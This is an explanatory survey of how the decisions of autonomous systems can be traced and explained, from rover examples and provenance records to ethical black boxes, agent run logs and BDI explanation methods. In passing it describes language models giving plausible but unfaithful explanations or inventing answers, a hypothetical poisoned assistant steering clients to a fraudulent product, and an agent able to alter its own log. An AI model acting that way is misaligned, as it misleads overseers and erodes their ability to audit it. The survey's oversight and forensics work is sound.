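# Tracing and explaining the decisions of autonomous systems that cannot explain themselves to their human teammates

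## Why some systems need others to explain them

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or computer program that chooses actions without a person approving each one. People who work beside such systems often need to know why a system acted as it did. The research field that tries to tell them is called explainable AI, or explainable robotics when the system has a body. Some systems can explain their own decisions, but many need another program or a person to work out the reasons from outside.

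*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a hypothetical wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste. The rover takes a radiation reading at each waypoint, keeps a set distance from the steel drums and avoids high-radiation areas where it can. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, its sensors detect something that the software classifies as an obstacle, so the rover drives to Waypoint C instead. Its operator, who expected it at B, asks why it went to C.

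In the design that Luckcuck and colleagues propose, all sensor information and all high-level decisions pass through one central unit. Part of that unit stores them and uses them to answer this question, replying that there was an obstacle between A and B and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles. Without that unit, the operator has a rover in the wrong place and no information to explain why. The rover here is the performing system, the autonomous system whose decision a person wants explained. The explainer is whatever produces the explanation, and it may be a part of the performing system, a separate program or a human investigator.

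A performing system can be unable to explain its decisions for three different reasons. The first is that it may have no means of explanation. A rover can hold in memory the statement that made it turn but have no function that retrieves the statement and puts it into words, or it may overwrite the statement a second later. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) lists what an agent needs to explain itself: a way to represent its choices in terms people understand, a memory of the options it considered and the reasons for its selections, and the ability to find the relevant information when someone asks. At the time, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that could explain everything they wanted explained, from making a plan to departing from it.

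The decision process may also be learned and unreadable. Suppose a trained neural network steers the rover. Its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, consists of many numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody wrote "obstacle" or "keep clear" into any of them. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, call such networks black boxes because they lack a symbolic level that a person could interpret. Better record-keeping does not solve this problem, because nobody could read even a complete copy of the network's state at the moment of the turn.

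Other systems can explain themselves fluently, but their explanations may not match what produced the decision. Language models are the usual example. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their explanations can persuade people and still miss the computations behind the output. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) warns that a language model that answers questions on a robot's behalf may make up the answers if it has no access to logs of what the robot did. Both problems can occur in one machine, when a learned policy chooses actions it cannot explain and a language model provides the explanations.

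### What an explainer can get at

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that people investigating an AI incident should ask what they can access before asking what type of system was involved, because access limits what they can collect and how confident they can be in their conclusions.

An explainer that can observe only the rover's outward behaviour can establish what happened and when, but not why. An obstacle, a high radiation reading, a low battery or a mistyped waypoint could all lead to the same turn.

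An explainer with access to inputs and outputs can also see the sensor readings that went in and the commands that came out. If it can submit its own inputs too, which is how *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access, it can test whether the rover still turns when given the same readings with the obstacle removed. Such tests can show what the decision depends on, but not how the system got from the readings to the turn. An investigator who arrives after the event may be unable to run even these tests on the original model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a model's provider can update it silently, after which nobody can reproduce the original behaviour.

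Being able to read a system's internal state makes its decisions much easier to explain. A belief-desire-intention agent chooses actions from explicitly stored beliefs, goals and plans, so reading its state comes close to reading its reasons. In a system built around a language model, the readable part consists of logs, instructions, retrieved documents and records of the tools the model used. These show the context of a decision but not how the model reached it.

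An explainer with access to a network's weights and activity can see every number in the network and how strongly each unit responds to a given input. It can also change the numbers and observe the effect. However, almost nothing it sees is labeled with what it represents.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and can replay the components it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can look inside it and test whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to experiment on a simpler model built to imitate the original, so its conclusion is the weakest of the three.

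A higher grade of access does not always include the lower ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that access is often fragmented, so that an investigator has the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the instructions. Someone with the rover's full network but no record of that afternoon's sensor readings is worse placed to explain the turn than someone with a plain log. The terms also vary between papers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to logs and other deployment records without the model's internals, whereas *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* uses it for partial views of the internals, such as the activity of some units. The same paper adds a category separate from these grades, "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how people developed and deployed the system. For the rover, that would include why its designers chose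 a particular safe distance from the drums, which an investigator could not learn by examining the rover.

### What teammates ask, and what for

The operator's question is contrastive, meaning it has the form "why did you do X instead of F?" Researchers call F, the course of action that the person had in mind, the foil. People also ask many other kinds of questions. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want the robot to be able to answer.

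| Kind of question | How the rover's operator might put it | Share of the questions collected |
|---|---|---|
| What | Did you take a reading at Waypoint A? | 21.4% (details of what the robot did) |
| Why, and why not | Why did you go to C? Why not to B? | 9.8% |
| What if | What happens if the way to C is blocked too? | about 4% |
| What next | Will you go back to B afterwards? | about 1.5% |

Many of the remaining questions were about what else the robot could do and how well the task had gone. Only 28% of the why-questions named a foil. In the others, the explainer would have to guess the foil, for instance from the alternatives within reach.

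Participants also rated how much each of their questions mattered to them. Questions about how the robot would cope with difficulties and make sure it was acting correctly rated highest. Why-questions ranked eleventh of twelve categories, although the field has put most of its effort into answering them. But the participants were watching clips from public demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure, so little in the clips needed a reason. Sado and colleagues argue that people need reasons when an agent they are depending on fails or finishes a task in an unexpected way. The ratings may well understate how much why-questions matter in those situations.

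Luckcuck and colleagues add a question about what the system will not do. If Waypoint X is too close to a drum, a nuclear inspector might ask the rover "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" to check that the safety rule holds before anyone trusts the rover in the store.

Answers help people predict what a system will do. A participant in the household study asked why the robot had put the tools where it did "so next time I can find them". Answers also help people intervene, since an operator who learns that something blocks the way to B can have it moved. They help people find faults too. If the operator looks and the way is clear, something is wrong with the sensors or with the software that interprets them. Over many such exchanges, people judge how far to rely on the system, and in which conditions. These uses need different amounts of detail. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest giving less detail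 in an emergency, because someone who has to intervene within seconds needs one short clause, but someone looking for a fault may want the raw sensor image.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the operator hears about the obstacle, looks at the camera and sees a pallet near the route to B. She is satisfied, but whether she should be depends on whether the explanation is faithful as well as plausible. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should distinguish the two much more sharply than they do.

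If the pallet had instead stood harmlessly to one side and the rover had turned because a radiation reading crossed a limit, the answer about the obstacle would be just as convincing, but false. It would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The operator would have the pallet moved and send the rover out again without anyone looking into the radiation. The rover would then go to C again.

In another version of the example, the floor is wet and the rover's vision software mistakes a reflection for a solid object. The explanation "The software registered an obstacle ahead" is now faithful, because that is what made the rover turn. But the operator sees an empty corridor, so she finds the explanation implausible and dismisses it. An engineer looking for the fault would have needed that explanation.

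Definitions of plausibility vary slightly. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines it in terms of coherence with human reasoning, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) in terms of the user's understanding of how the model works. Under both definitions, plausibility depends on the listener, so researchers can measure it by asking listeners. They cannot measure faithfulness by asking people, because it depends on the system. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they would not need the explanation.

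An explanation can help people do better work without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

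The argument that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful applies most strongly to learned systems. If the rover keeps readable beliefs and plans, a person can check an explanation against the trace, the time-ordered record of what the system perceived, held internally, decided and did. A neural network offers nothing comparable to check against, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly decisive input to see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of such a network will be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. For the rover, that might mean trusting a method to explain decisions about obstacles but not decisions about radiation.

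There is still strong pressure to make explanations plausible, because one purpose of an explanation is to persuade. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a paper on medical advice programs, lists four functions of a good explanation, including persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate. A plausible explanation can do this whether or not it is true. The risk of a plausible but false explanation is greatest when the explanation is post hoc, meaning that the explainer builds it after the decision, because nothing forces it to follow the steps that led to the decision.

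### Two tasks

Explaining a decision therefore takes two pieces of work, reconstructing the reasons and presenting them to a particular person, and either can fail while the other succeeds. The story about the pallet was a bad reconstruction, though well presented. A print-out of every number in the rover's network would be accurate but useless. Langley and colleagues separate the two in their definition of an agent that can explain itself. The agent must record its decisions, then give reports and answers in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, but it need not store the records in those terms.

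Early programs that explained their own decisions gave too much detail and left out the reasons behind their rules. The expert systems of the 1970s applied hand-written if-then rules and explained themselves by printing the rules they had used, or "fired". *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how this worked in MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating infections: a physician who typed WHY in reply to one of its questions was shown the rule the program was trying to apply, translated into English. Such print-outs matched the program closely but served users poorly. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* shows one from a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. For a patient with a thyroid condition, it listed the condition's removal from one internal list, its addition to two others and the setting of a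 "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps were book-keeping, and the physician had to infer that the dose was being reduced. In 1994, Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* made the same complaint about software that flew simulated fighter aircraft and had to answer questions after a mission: explanations based on fired rules held too much implementation detail and lacked the rationale. Better presentation could have dealt with the detail, but the rationale was not in the program. Programmers had needed the medical reasons to write the rules, but the program could run without them, just as a cook, in Swartout's comparison, can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. For example, one of MYCIN's rules barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* notes that the rules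 nowhere included the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Users seem to have missed such reasons most. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), twenty practising auditors evaluated a system's output, and justifications changed their attitude to it more than any other type of explanation did, although the study measured acceptance and not whether the auditors were right to accept the output.

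## Recording what the system knew and did

An explainer outside the performing system can report only reasons that were recorded at the time. If the software overwrites the rover's belief about the obstacle before that belief is saved, anyone who later answers the operator's question is guessing.

Besides positions and times, the trace needs both the sensor reading and the software's interpretation of it, because on the wet floor the camera image was accurate and the interpretation was wrong. It also needs the goal and the rules in force, such as the distance to keep from the drums. It should include the options the rover evaluated, or nobody can use the record to explain why the rover didn't choose a different one. Finally, it needs links showing which reading led to which interpretation and which interpretation went into which choice. Without these links, an investigator can relate thousands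 of entries only by their timing.

Recent recorders for robots try to save all of this. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes software that stores a robot's sensor data and motor commands together with its interpretations of what it sensed and its checks on its own work. Its vision system is a tree of small steps, such as detecting an object or estimating its position. Each step labels its own result, so an engineer could find the one that labeled a reflection as an obstacle. *Traceable World State* (2026) proposes a record in which statements about the world carry a confidence value and a reference to the evidence for them. The software adds a new version of a statement instead of editing the old one, so an investigator can recover the robot's information about the world at any earlier moment, even if later readings contradicted it.

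### The provenance model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for such links in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering something. The format has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, and it may be a physical object, a digital one or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program.

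An entity's aspects are fixed, so a thing that changes becomes a new entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, driving from Boston to Cambridge uses the entity "car in Boston" and generates the entity "car in Cambridge". The rover's beliefs about the corridor at 14:02 and 14:03 are likewise two entities, and the record can show which one the route planner used.

Seven relations connect the three types. In the rover's record they might look like this:

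| Relation | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity began to make use of an entity | Obstacle detection used image 212 |
| WasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | "Obstacle ahead" came from obstacle detection |
| WasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced | Route planning used the output of obstacle detection |
| WasDerivedFrom | One entity arose from another | "Obstacle ahead" arose from image 212 |
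| WasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The planning software carried out route planning |
| WasAttributedTo | An entity is credited to an agent | The route to C is the planning software's |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted with another's authority | The planning software acted for the operator |

Together these entries form a graph whose arrows point back in time. The route to C points to the planning activity that generated it. Planning points to the two entities it used, "obstacle ahead" and the rule against collisions. "Obstacle ahead" points to obstacle detection, which points to image 212. Planning also points to the planning software, which points to the operator. An explainer that follows the arrows from the route to C finds the obstacle and the rule first, then the image, and can stop once it has enough information for the person asking. The format can also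 store a plan as an entity, so the record includes both what the rover was supposed to do and what it did.

Derivation is the hardest relation to establish. Moreau and Missier describe an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. Suppose the rover's planner read the battery level as well as the obstacle report. The record shows that it used both, but not whether the battery level contributed to the turn, and the standard does not specify how to find out. The record can rule out a contribution, since an entity cannot have affected an activity that had not yet begun to use it. If the battery warning reached the planner only after the turn, it did not cause the turn.

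### Allied IMPACT

Military researchers applied this format to IMPACT, a prototype command system in which one operator directs a team of simulated unmanned vehicles without steering them. Researchers from Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada worked on the allied version, which they intended for teams of more than a dozen vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made task such as inspecting a point or watching over another vehicle, and software determines which vehicles carry it out and how.

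A play can begin with a chat message. The Task Manager, a software component, scans the operator's chat for relevant content. A message about a suspicious boat, for example, might lead it to create a task to inspect the boat. Some tasks correspond directly to a play, and the Task Manager fills in the settings for those plays. Other software compares the play's constraints with the current state of every vehicle and proposes a set of solutions, with the best one at the top. The operator can accept that solution or pick another. She can also set up "working agreements" in advance that state what the software may do without her approval. Under such an agreement, the Task Manager starts the play itself.

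All these components exchange messages through a central hub. The researchers attached a recorder to the hub to convert messages of interest into provenance entries, so they did not have to alter the components. The record of an ordinary play represents the mission as an entity generated by the play call, derived from the set of proposed solutions, and attributed to the operator and the aircraft that flew it. When software starts a play, the record names the component that did so, which lets anyone who looks later see whether a person or a program made the choice.

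*Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* (Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues, 2018) works through a case in which an operator needs to know why a vehicle changed tasks. An unmanned aircraft is shadowing a suspected hostile craft when another vehicle, without being ordered to, leaves its task and becomes a communications relay. The explainer starts at the relay activity and follows the links back. The shadowing aircraft was about to move out of communications range, and a component that checks policies predicted a violation and raised an alert. A plan monitor responded by requesting a relay so that the aircraft could continue its mission. The Task Manager then called the relay play, and the system chose a vehicle that was only carrying out a background task.

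The same links can be followed forwards. If a report of hostile forces turns out to be false, the record shows which plays depended on it, and the operator can release the vehicles.

An operator could also ask what blocked a play. Suppose she wants an inspection by infrared camera and the system offers no vehicle. The recorded request includes the camera constraint, and the vehicles' status messages show that one aircraft with such a camera was on another mission, a second was low on energy and a third would have had to cross a restricted zone. An explainer could list the constraint that ruled out each vehicle, and she could then decide which one to relax. But provenance relations describe what happened, so they have no activity to describe when a play never ran. The record supports this answer only if the system logs the check, with every candidate and the constraint it failed, or saves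 enough for someone to repeat it.

Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues wanted to present these records as narrated stories. Their software arranges the entries in a tree using Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how each part of a text relates to another. It can then cut branches the operator does not need without making the rest incoherent. Templates turn each entry into a piece of the presentation. A virtual human was to narrate the presentation over maps, images and video, with an apparent emotional state that conveyed urgency or uncertainty. The paper demonstrates this on the relay case, using simple rules to traverse the graph, and reports no test with operators.

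The recorder used only the messages that passed between the IMPACT components, so it would work just as well if a trained neural network chose the vehicles. The record would show which vehicle states and constraints the network received, which vehicle it chose and what followed, but not why it chose one suitable aircraft over another. In the provenance model's terms, the "used" and "generated" entries would be reliable, but any claim about derivation would be a guess.

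People can still answer many questions from records like these, because a surprising action often results from several components acting in sequence. In the relay case, the handovers between components explain nearly everything the operator wanted to know. The record also shows what information was available to each component when it made a decision. If the network sent an aircraft to the wrong place because its last position report was ten minutes old, someone could see that from the record without looking inside the network.

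### Storing changes instead of whole states

Recording takes time and storage, and a recorder that slows a system down may change its behaviour. In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017) measured how recording affected the speed of belief-desire-intention agents. They ran four agents that controlled characters in the video game Unreal Tournament 3 and counted how many decision cycles the agents completed per minute under different kinds of recording.

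| What the trace stored | Decision cycles per minute, all four agents | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Incoming events only | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Events, and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus places in the program code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Storing every state in full cut the agents to about a tenth of their normal speed. Storing only the changes, even with their locations in the code, slowed the agents by about 10% and took about 1/74 of the space. For example, if an agent holds 200 beliefs and one changes, a full snapshot writes all 200 again, while a record of changes writes one line. To recover an earlier state, the debugger starts from a known state and applies or undoes the changes in between.

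Storing only incoming events adds almost no overhead, but the debugger then has to run the agent again to recover a state. This took about 2.5 seconds for a one-minute run, compared with half a second when the trace recorded changes to the agent's state. Rerunning also fails if the agent makes random choices, because the second run may go differently.

The recorder has to save the actual change, which may differ from the command the program gave. A command to add a belief that the agent already holds changes nothing, so undoing that command would wrongly delete the belief. Other changes happen without a command. In GOAL, the programming language of these agents, a goal disappears automatically once the agent achieves it. For this reason, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker argue that the recorder must be part of the software that runs the agent program.

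They also checked whether recording altered what the agents did. Students had written 126 agent systems for simulated robots that carry blocks, and the researchers ran these nearly 23,000 times. The same failures appeared with and without recording. In systems of three agents, it took 11 runs on average to reproduce all the failures seen at first, and in a few cases as many as 300, so someone without a trace may need many runs to see a failure again.

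A record of beliefs and goals does not answer every question. To answer why-questions from a robot's users, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, extended the trace to include the plans that applied, each plan condition the agent tested and found true, and the plan it selected. They also numbered the agent's intentions, the partly completed plans it is pursuing, because an agent may switch between several. Otherwise the trace could show an action and a set of beliefs without showing which plan connected them.

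These savings depend on a state made up of separate statements, few of which change at a time. In a neural network, a new camera image changes the activity of many units at once, so storing only the differences saves little space. It is usually more efficient to store the inputs, the exact version of the network and any random numbers it used, and to recompute the activity when someone needs it.

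### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry recorders too. They argued that investigators would need them to discover why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without them.

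*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The box stores one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the state of the box, and many timestamped records of the robot's operation. When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest operation records, so traces of a fault that began long before an accident may be lost. Data flows only from the robot to the box, which keeps the box from affecting the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also hoped that robots could use the box to answer "Why did you just do that?", but conceded that a robot reading its own box would break the one-way rule.

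The draft has a field for a decision and the reason for it, but that field is optional, as are all the sensor and motor fields. A box could comply while storing little more than timestamps and a checksum, which is a short code computed from a record and used to detect accidental damage. The checksum gives little protection against deliberate tampering, since anyone who alters a record can compute a new one. Later designs address tampering more directly. *Traceable World State* includes a log in which alterations leave evidence. The project described in *Dataset to evaluate BCubed (Blockchain-based Black Box) and ACOLYTE* uses a blockchain, a chain of records that is hard to alter afterwards, and tested it on a service robot in four scenarios.

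In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield reports that his group built versions of the box for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. The group then tested the idea on staged accidents, described on the news page of RoboTIPS (2025), the project behind the box. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident involving a care robot. An expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's logs, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, investigators looked into a fictional case of a girl distressed by her toy robot dog, in a scenario that included a software virus that altered the dog's behaviour. They used testimony and the recorded data to find the cause of the misbehaviour.

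Both results are encouraging, but the organisers had written the accidents themselves, and RoboTIPS mentions no second team that worked without the recorder, so it is unclear how much the recorder added to the witnesses' accounts. The project also took the standard to a roundtable with a British parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, and in February 2025 it presented its findings from the mock investigations at a conference in Paris.

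### The run logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and uses the model's output to choose which tools to run, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. A typical run log in 2026 records each model call with its input and output text, each tool call with its settings and result, and the messages the agent exchanged with people or other agents. This data is fairly easy to collect because, like the messages in IMPACT, it passes between separate pieces of software.

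Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, say people should be able to see an AI agent's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, policies, tool inputs and outputs, and outcomes. An ordinary run log records tool inputs and outputs and most of the outcomes. It shows goals, beliefs and plans only where the model put them into words, and those words may not match what produced the output. Raza and colleagues also find significant gaps in the methods for interpreting tool use, memory and groups of agents. They propose a standard record, the Minimal Explanation Packet, to support several transparency objectives.

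The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which shows what happened and when, from a decision trail, which shows how the decision came about. In hiring, for example, software may interview candidates and summarise their answers for a manager, who then makes the choice. The audit trail records that the manager approved a candidate, but it may not record what the summary left out or whether the manager looked at the original answers. A log can also lack relevant context. One database may list a customer's account as active while another holds a compliance restriction on it. If an agent reads only the first, its log will accurately show what it read, but not that it should have checked elsewhere. TechTarget gives examples like these but does not count how many companies' logs fall short.

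Authority is often the hardest thing to recover. An agent may act through an account that someone set up months earlier, so the log shows that the account issued a refund but not who requested it, who allowed the agent to issue refunds, or what limit they set. An approval entry helps only if it also shows what the approver saw. The provenance model's ActedOnBehalfOf relation can record whom the agent acted for, and IMPACT's working agreements are the kind of permission that a log could store alongside the action. If one agent passes work to another, each handover needs its own entry, or the trail ends at the last agent in the chain. An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its log might also be able to change the log, which is a good reason to copy the one-way flow of the ethical black box.

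### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor it once it is on the market and check how it is operating. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

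These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 12 does not require a log to contain reasons or rejected options, and for most systems it specifies no fields. But logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

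## Deriving reasons from a readable trace

When a system stores its beliefs, goals and plans as readable statements and logs them as they are used, a program can work out the reasons for an action by following fixed rules. Most research on this concerns belief-desire-intention agents. Koeman and colleagues define beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is pursuing now, usually stored with the partly completed plans for reaching them. Many programs don't separate desires from goals. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), for example, treats them as the same because its robots adopt every desire as a goal immediately.

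The programmer writes the agent's plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a condition that must hold before the agent may use it, and a list of steps. The rover in the waste store might have two plans for the goal of inspecting the next waypoint. One can be used if the way to B is clear, and its step is to drive to B. The other can be used if an obstacle is between A and B, and its step is to drive to C.

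The agent runs through the same cycle many times a minute. In Gwendolen, the agent language that Koeman and colleagues worked with, the cycle has five stages:

1. The agent picks one of its intentions to work on, normally the next in a queue.
2. If that intention has no plan yet, the agent collects every plan whose trigger matches and whose condition follows from its current beliefs and goals.
3. It picks one of these plans, by default the one that comes first in the program.
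4. It carries out one step, which may be an action, a new goal, or the addition or removal of a belief.
5. It reads its sensors. Anything new becomes an intention to add a belief, and anything it no longer perceives becomes an intention to remove one.

Every stage works on named items that a person can read, so a recorder can log each choice as the agent makes it.

### The "why did you do that?" button

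Several researchers and standards bodies have called for robots to have a button that lets a user ask about the last action. Koeman and colleagues built the software behind such a button. Its trace records changes to beliefs and goals, tests of plan conditions, choices of plans, every action, and every time the agent creates, selects or changes an intention.

The explanations come from a function written why(e, T), where T is the trace and e is an event at a particular step of it. The function has one rule for each type of event. Each rule specifies which earlier event to look for, and the function can then be applied to that earlier event in turn. For the rover's trip to C, the chain would run like this:

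| Question | What the function finds in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you drive to C? | The latest selection of a plan whose steps include driving to C | I selected a plan that included driving to C |
| Why did you select that plan? | The latest successful test of its condition, and the event that triggered it | I believed there was an obstacle between A and B, and I had the goal of inspecting the next waypoint |
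| Why did you believe there was an obstacle? | The creation of an intention to add that belief | I perceived it |
| Why did you have that goal? | The start of the program, or an earlier plan that included the goal | It was one of my initial goals |

The last plan the rover selected before the turn may belong to a different intention, such as monitoring its battery, so the function accepts only events with the same intention number as the action.

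The chain could continue to the start of the program, but few users would want that. By default it stops at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, which for the rover means after the second row. The user can click on part of the answer to go further. In a demonstration with a robot that lifts rubble, a user who has read why the robot lifted the rubble can click to ask why the robot believed it was at position (5, 5).

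Koeman and colleagues also left out the success of a plan's previous steps, which earlier tools for programmers had included as a reason for an action. The third step of a plan, for example, happens partly because the first two succeeded. Programmers looking for a fault need to know that, but the researchers judged that other users wouldn't normally think of it as part of an explanation. They expected to need it again for questions about why something did not happen, since an earlier step may have failed.

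The function's output is still in the program's notation. The developers of each application have to write a dictionary that matches each type of statement with a phrase, so that "state(X)" becomes "the robot is in state X". A second list translates the symbols of the language itself, so that "+!" becomes "added the goal". A raw trace is still long after translation. In the rubble example, a translated excerpt takes seven entries to record little more than the robot adopting the goal of holding the rubble. The why function shortens the trace by picking out the few events that are directly connected, however far apart they are.

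Koeman and colleagues tried the method on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route according to the wind and how much risk it should tolerate. The program's developers reviewed sample explanations and confirmed that they would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs. This is weak evidence because the developers already knew how the program worked, and the researchers describe their software as a prototype that they had not formally evaluated. When they turned on tracing for a second agent language, the software logged the right events without further work, but it displayed the plans as program code because nobody had written the translations.

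The prototype answers why-questions but not why-not questions. The rover's operator asked why it went to C instead of B, and she learned about the obstacle only because the condition of the plan for C happened to include it. If that condition had been just that the way to C was clear, pressing the button would have shown her only that, and she still would not know what was wrong with B.

### Explaining a choice from a tree of goals

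Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, deals with questions that name an alternative. The method builds on earlier work by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, which explained agents in the terms people use to explain themselves. People refer to what they believed, what they wanted and what they valued more, and Winikoff accordingly uses three kinds of explanatory factor:

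- D:N, a desire, means that the agent wanted to achieve N.
- B:C, a belief, means that the agent believed C.
- V:M<N, a valuing, means that the agent preferred N to M.

The factors come from a goal-plan tree, which sets out every way the agent can reach a goal. The main goal is at the top, its subgoals branch out below, and each branch ends in an action. An action may have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. A goal is one of five types. Two require the agent to do everything below them, either in a set order ("seq") or in any order ("all"). The other three require it to choose one option, which may be any of them ("one"), the first listed option whose condition holds ("sone"), or the only one available because the options exclude each other ("xone").

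Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Office coffee is free and decent, but a colleague called Ann has to be in her office. Shop coffee is good but costs money. The tree looks like this, with conditions in brackets:

```
get coffee (choose one)
├─ get kitchen coffee (in order)  [a staff card is available]
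│   ├─ get a staff card (choose one)
│   │   ├─ get own card           [has own card]
│   │   └─ get colleague's card   [colleague's card is available]
│   ├─ go to kitchen
│   └─ get coffee from kitchen
├─ get office coffee (in order)   [Ann is in her office]
│   └─ go to office, get pod, get coffee
└─ get shop coffee (in order)     [has money]
    └─ go to shop, pay, get coffee
```

One day the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks why the agent got its own card.

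To answer, the software collects factors from the action and every goal above it. It treats those goals as desires, except where the agent chooses one of several options, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". The only desire left is to get kitchen coffee.

Beliefs can enter the explanation in three ways. Some are preconditions of the action or of actions before it, unless an earlier action brought them about. An agent that buys coffee at the shop need not mention that it was at the shop, because it had just gone there. Others are conditions on the action or on a goal above it, such as that the agent had its own card and that a staff card was available. The rest are conditions that failed and so ruled out other options. For example, Ann was not in her office.

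Wherever the agent had a free choice and an unchosen option was available, the software adds a valuing, a statement that the agent preferred the option it took. The agent could have used the colleague's card or gone to the shop, so there are two valuings, which bring the full explanation to six factors.

The person may really have wanted to know why the agent got its own card instead of its colleague's. Winikoff treats the foil in such a question as a filter. Any goal that is above both the action X and the foil F served both equally, so it cannot explain the choice between them. In the definition of a full explanation, he replaces "N is above X" with a narrower relation:

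ancest_F(N, X) = N is above X, and N is not above F

There is one exception. The lowest goal that is above both X and F is the point at which the agent chose between them, so the software still looks there for options that were ruled out or less preferred. In the example, this is "get a staff card". The filter has the following effect on the six factors:

| Factor | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
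| D: get kitchen coffee | No | Either card would have served this goal |
| B: has own card | Yes | It is the condition on the action itself |
| B: a staff card is available | No | It is a condition on kitchen coffee, which is above both actions |
| B: Ann is not in her office | No | It bears on the choice between kitchen, office and shop |
| V: own card preferred to colleague's | Yes | It bears on the choice between the two cards |
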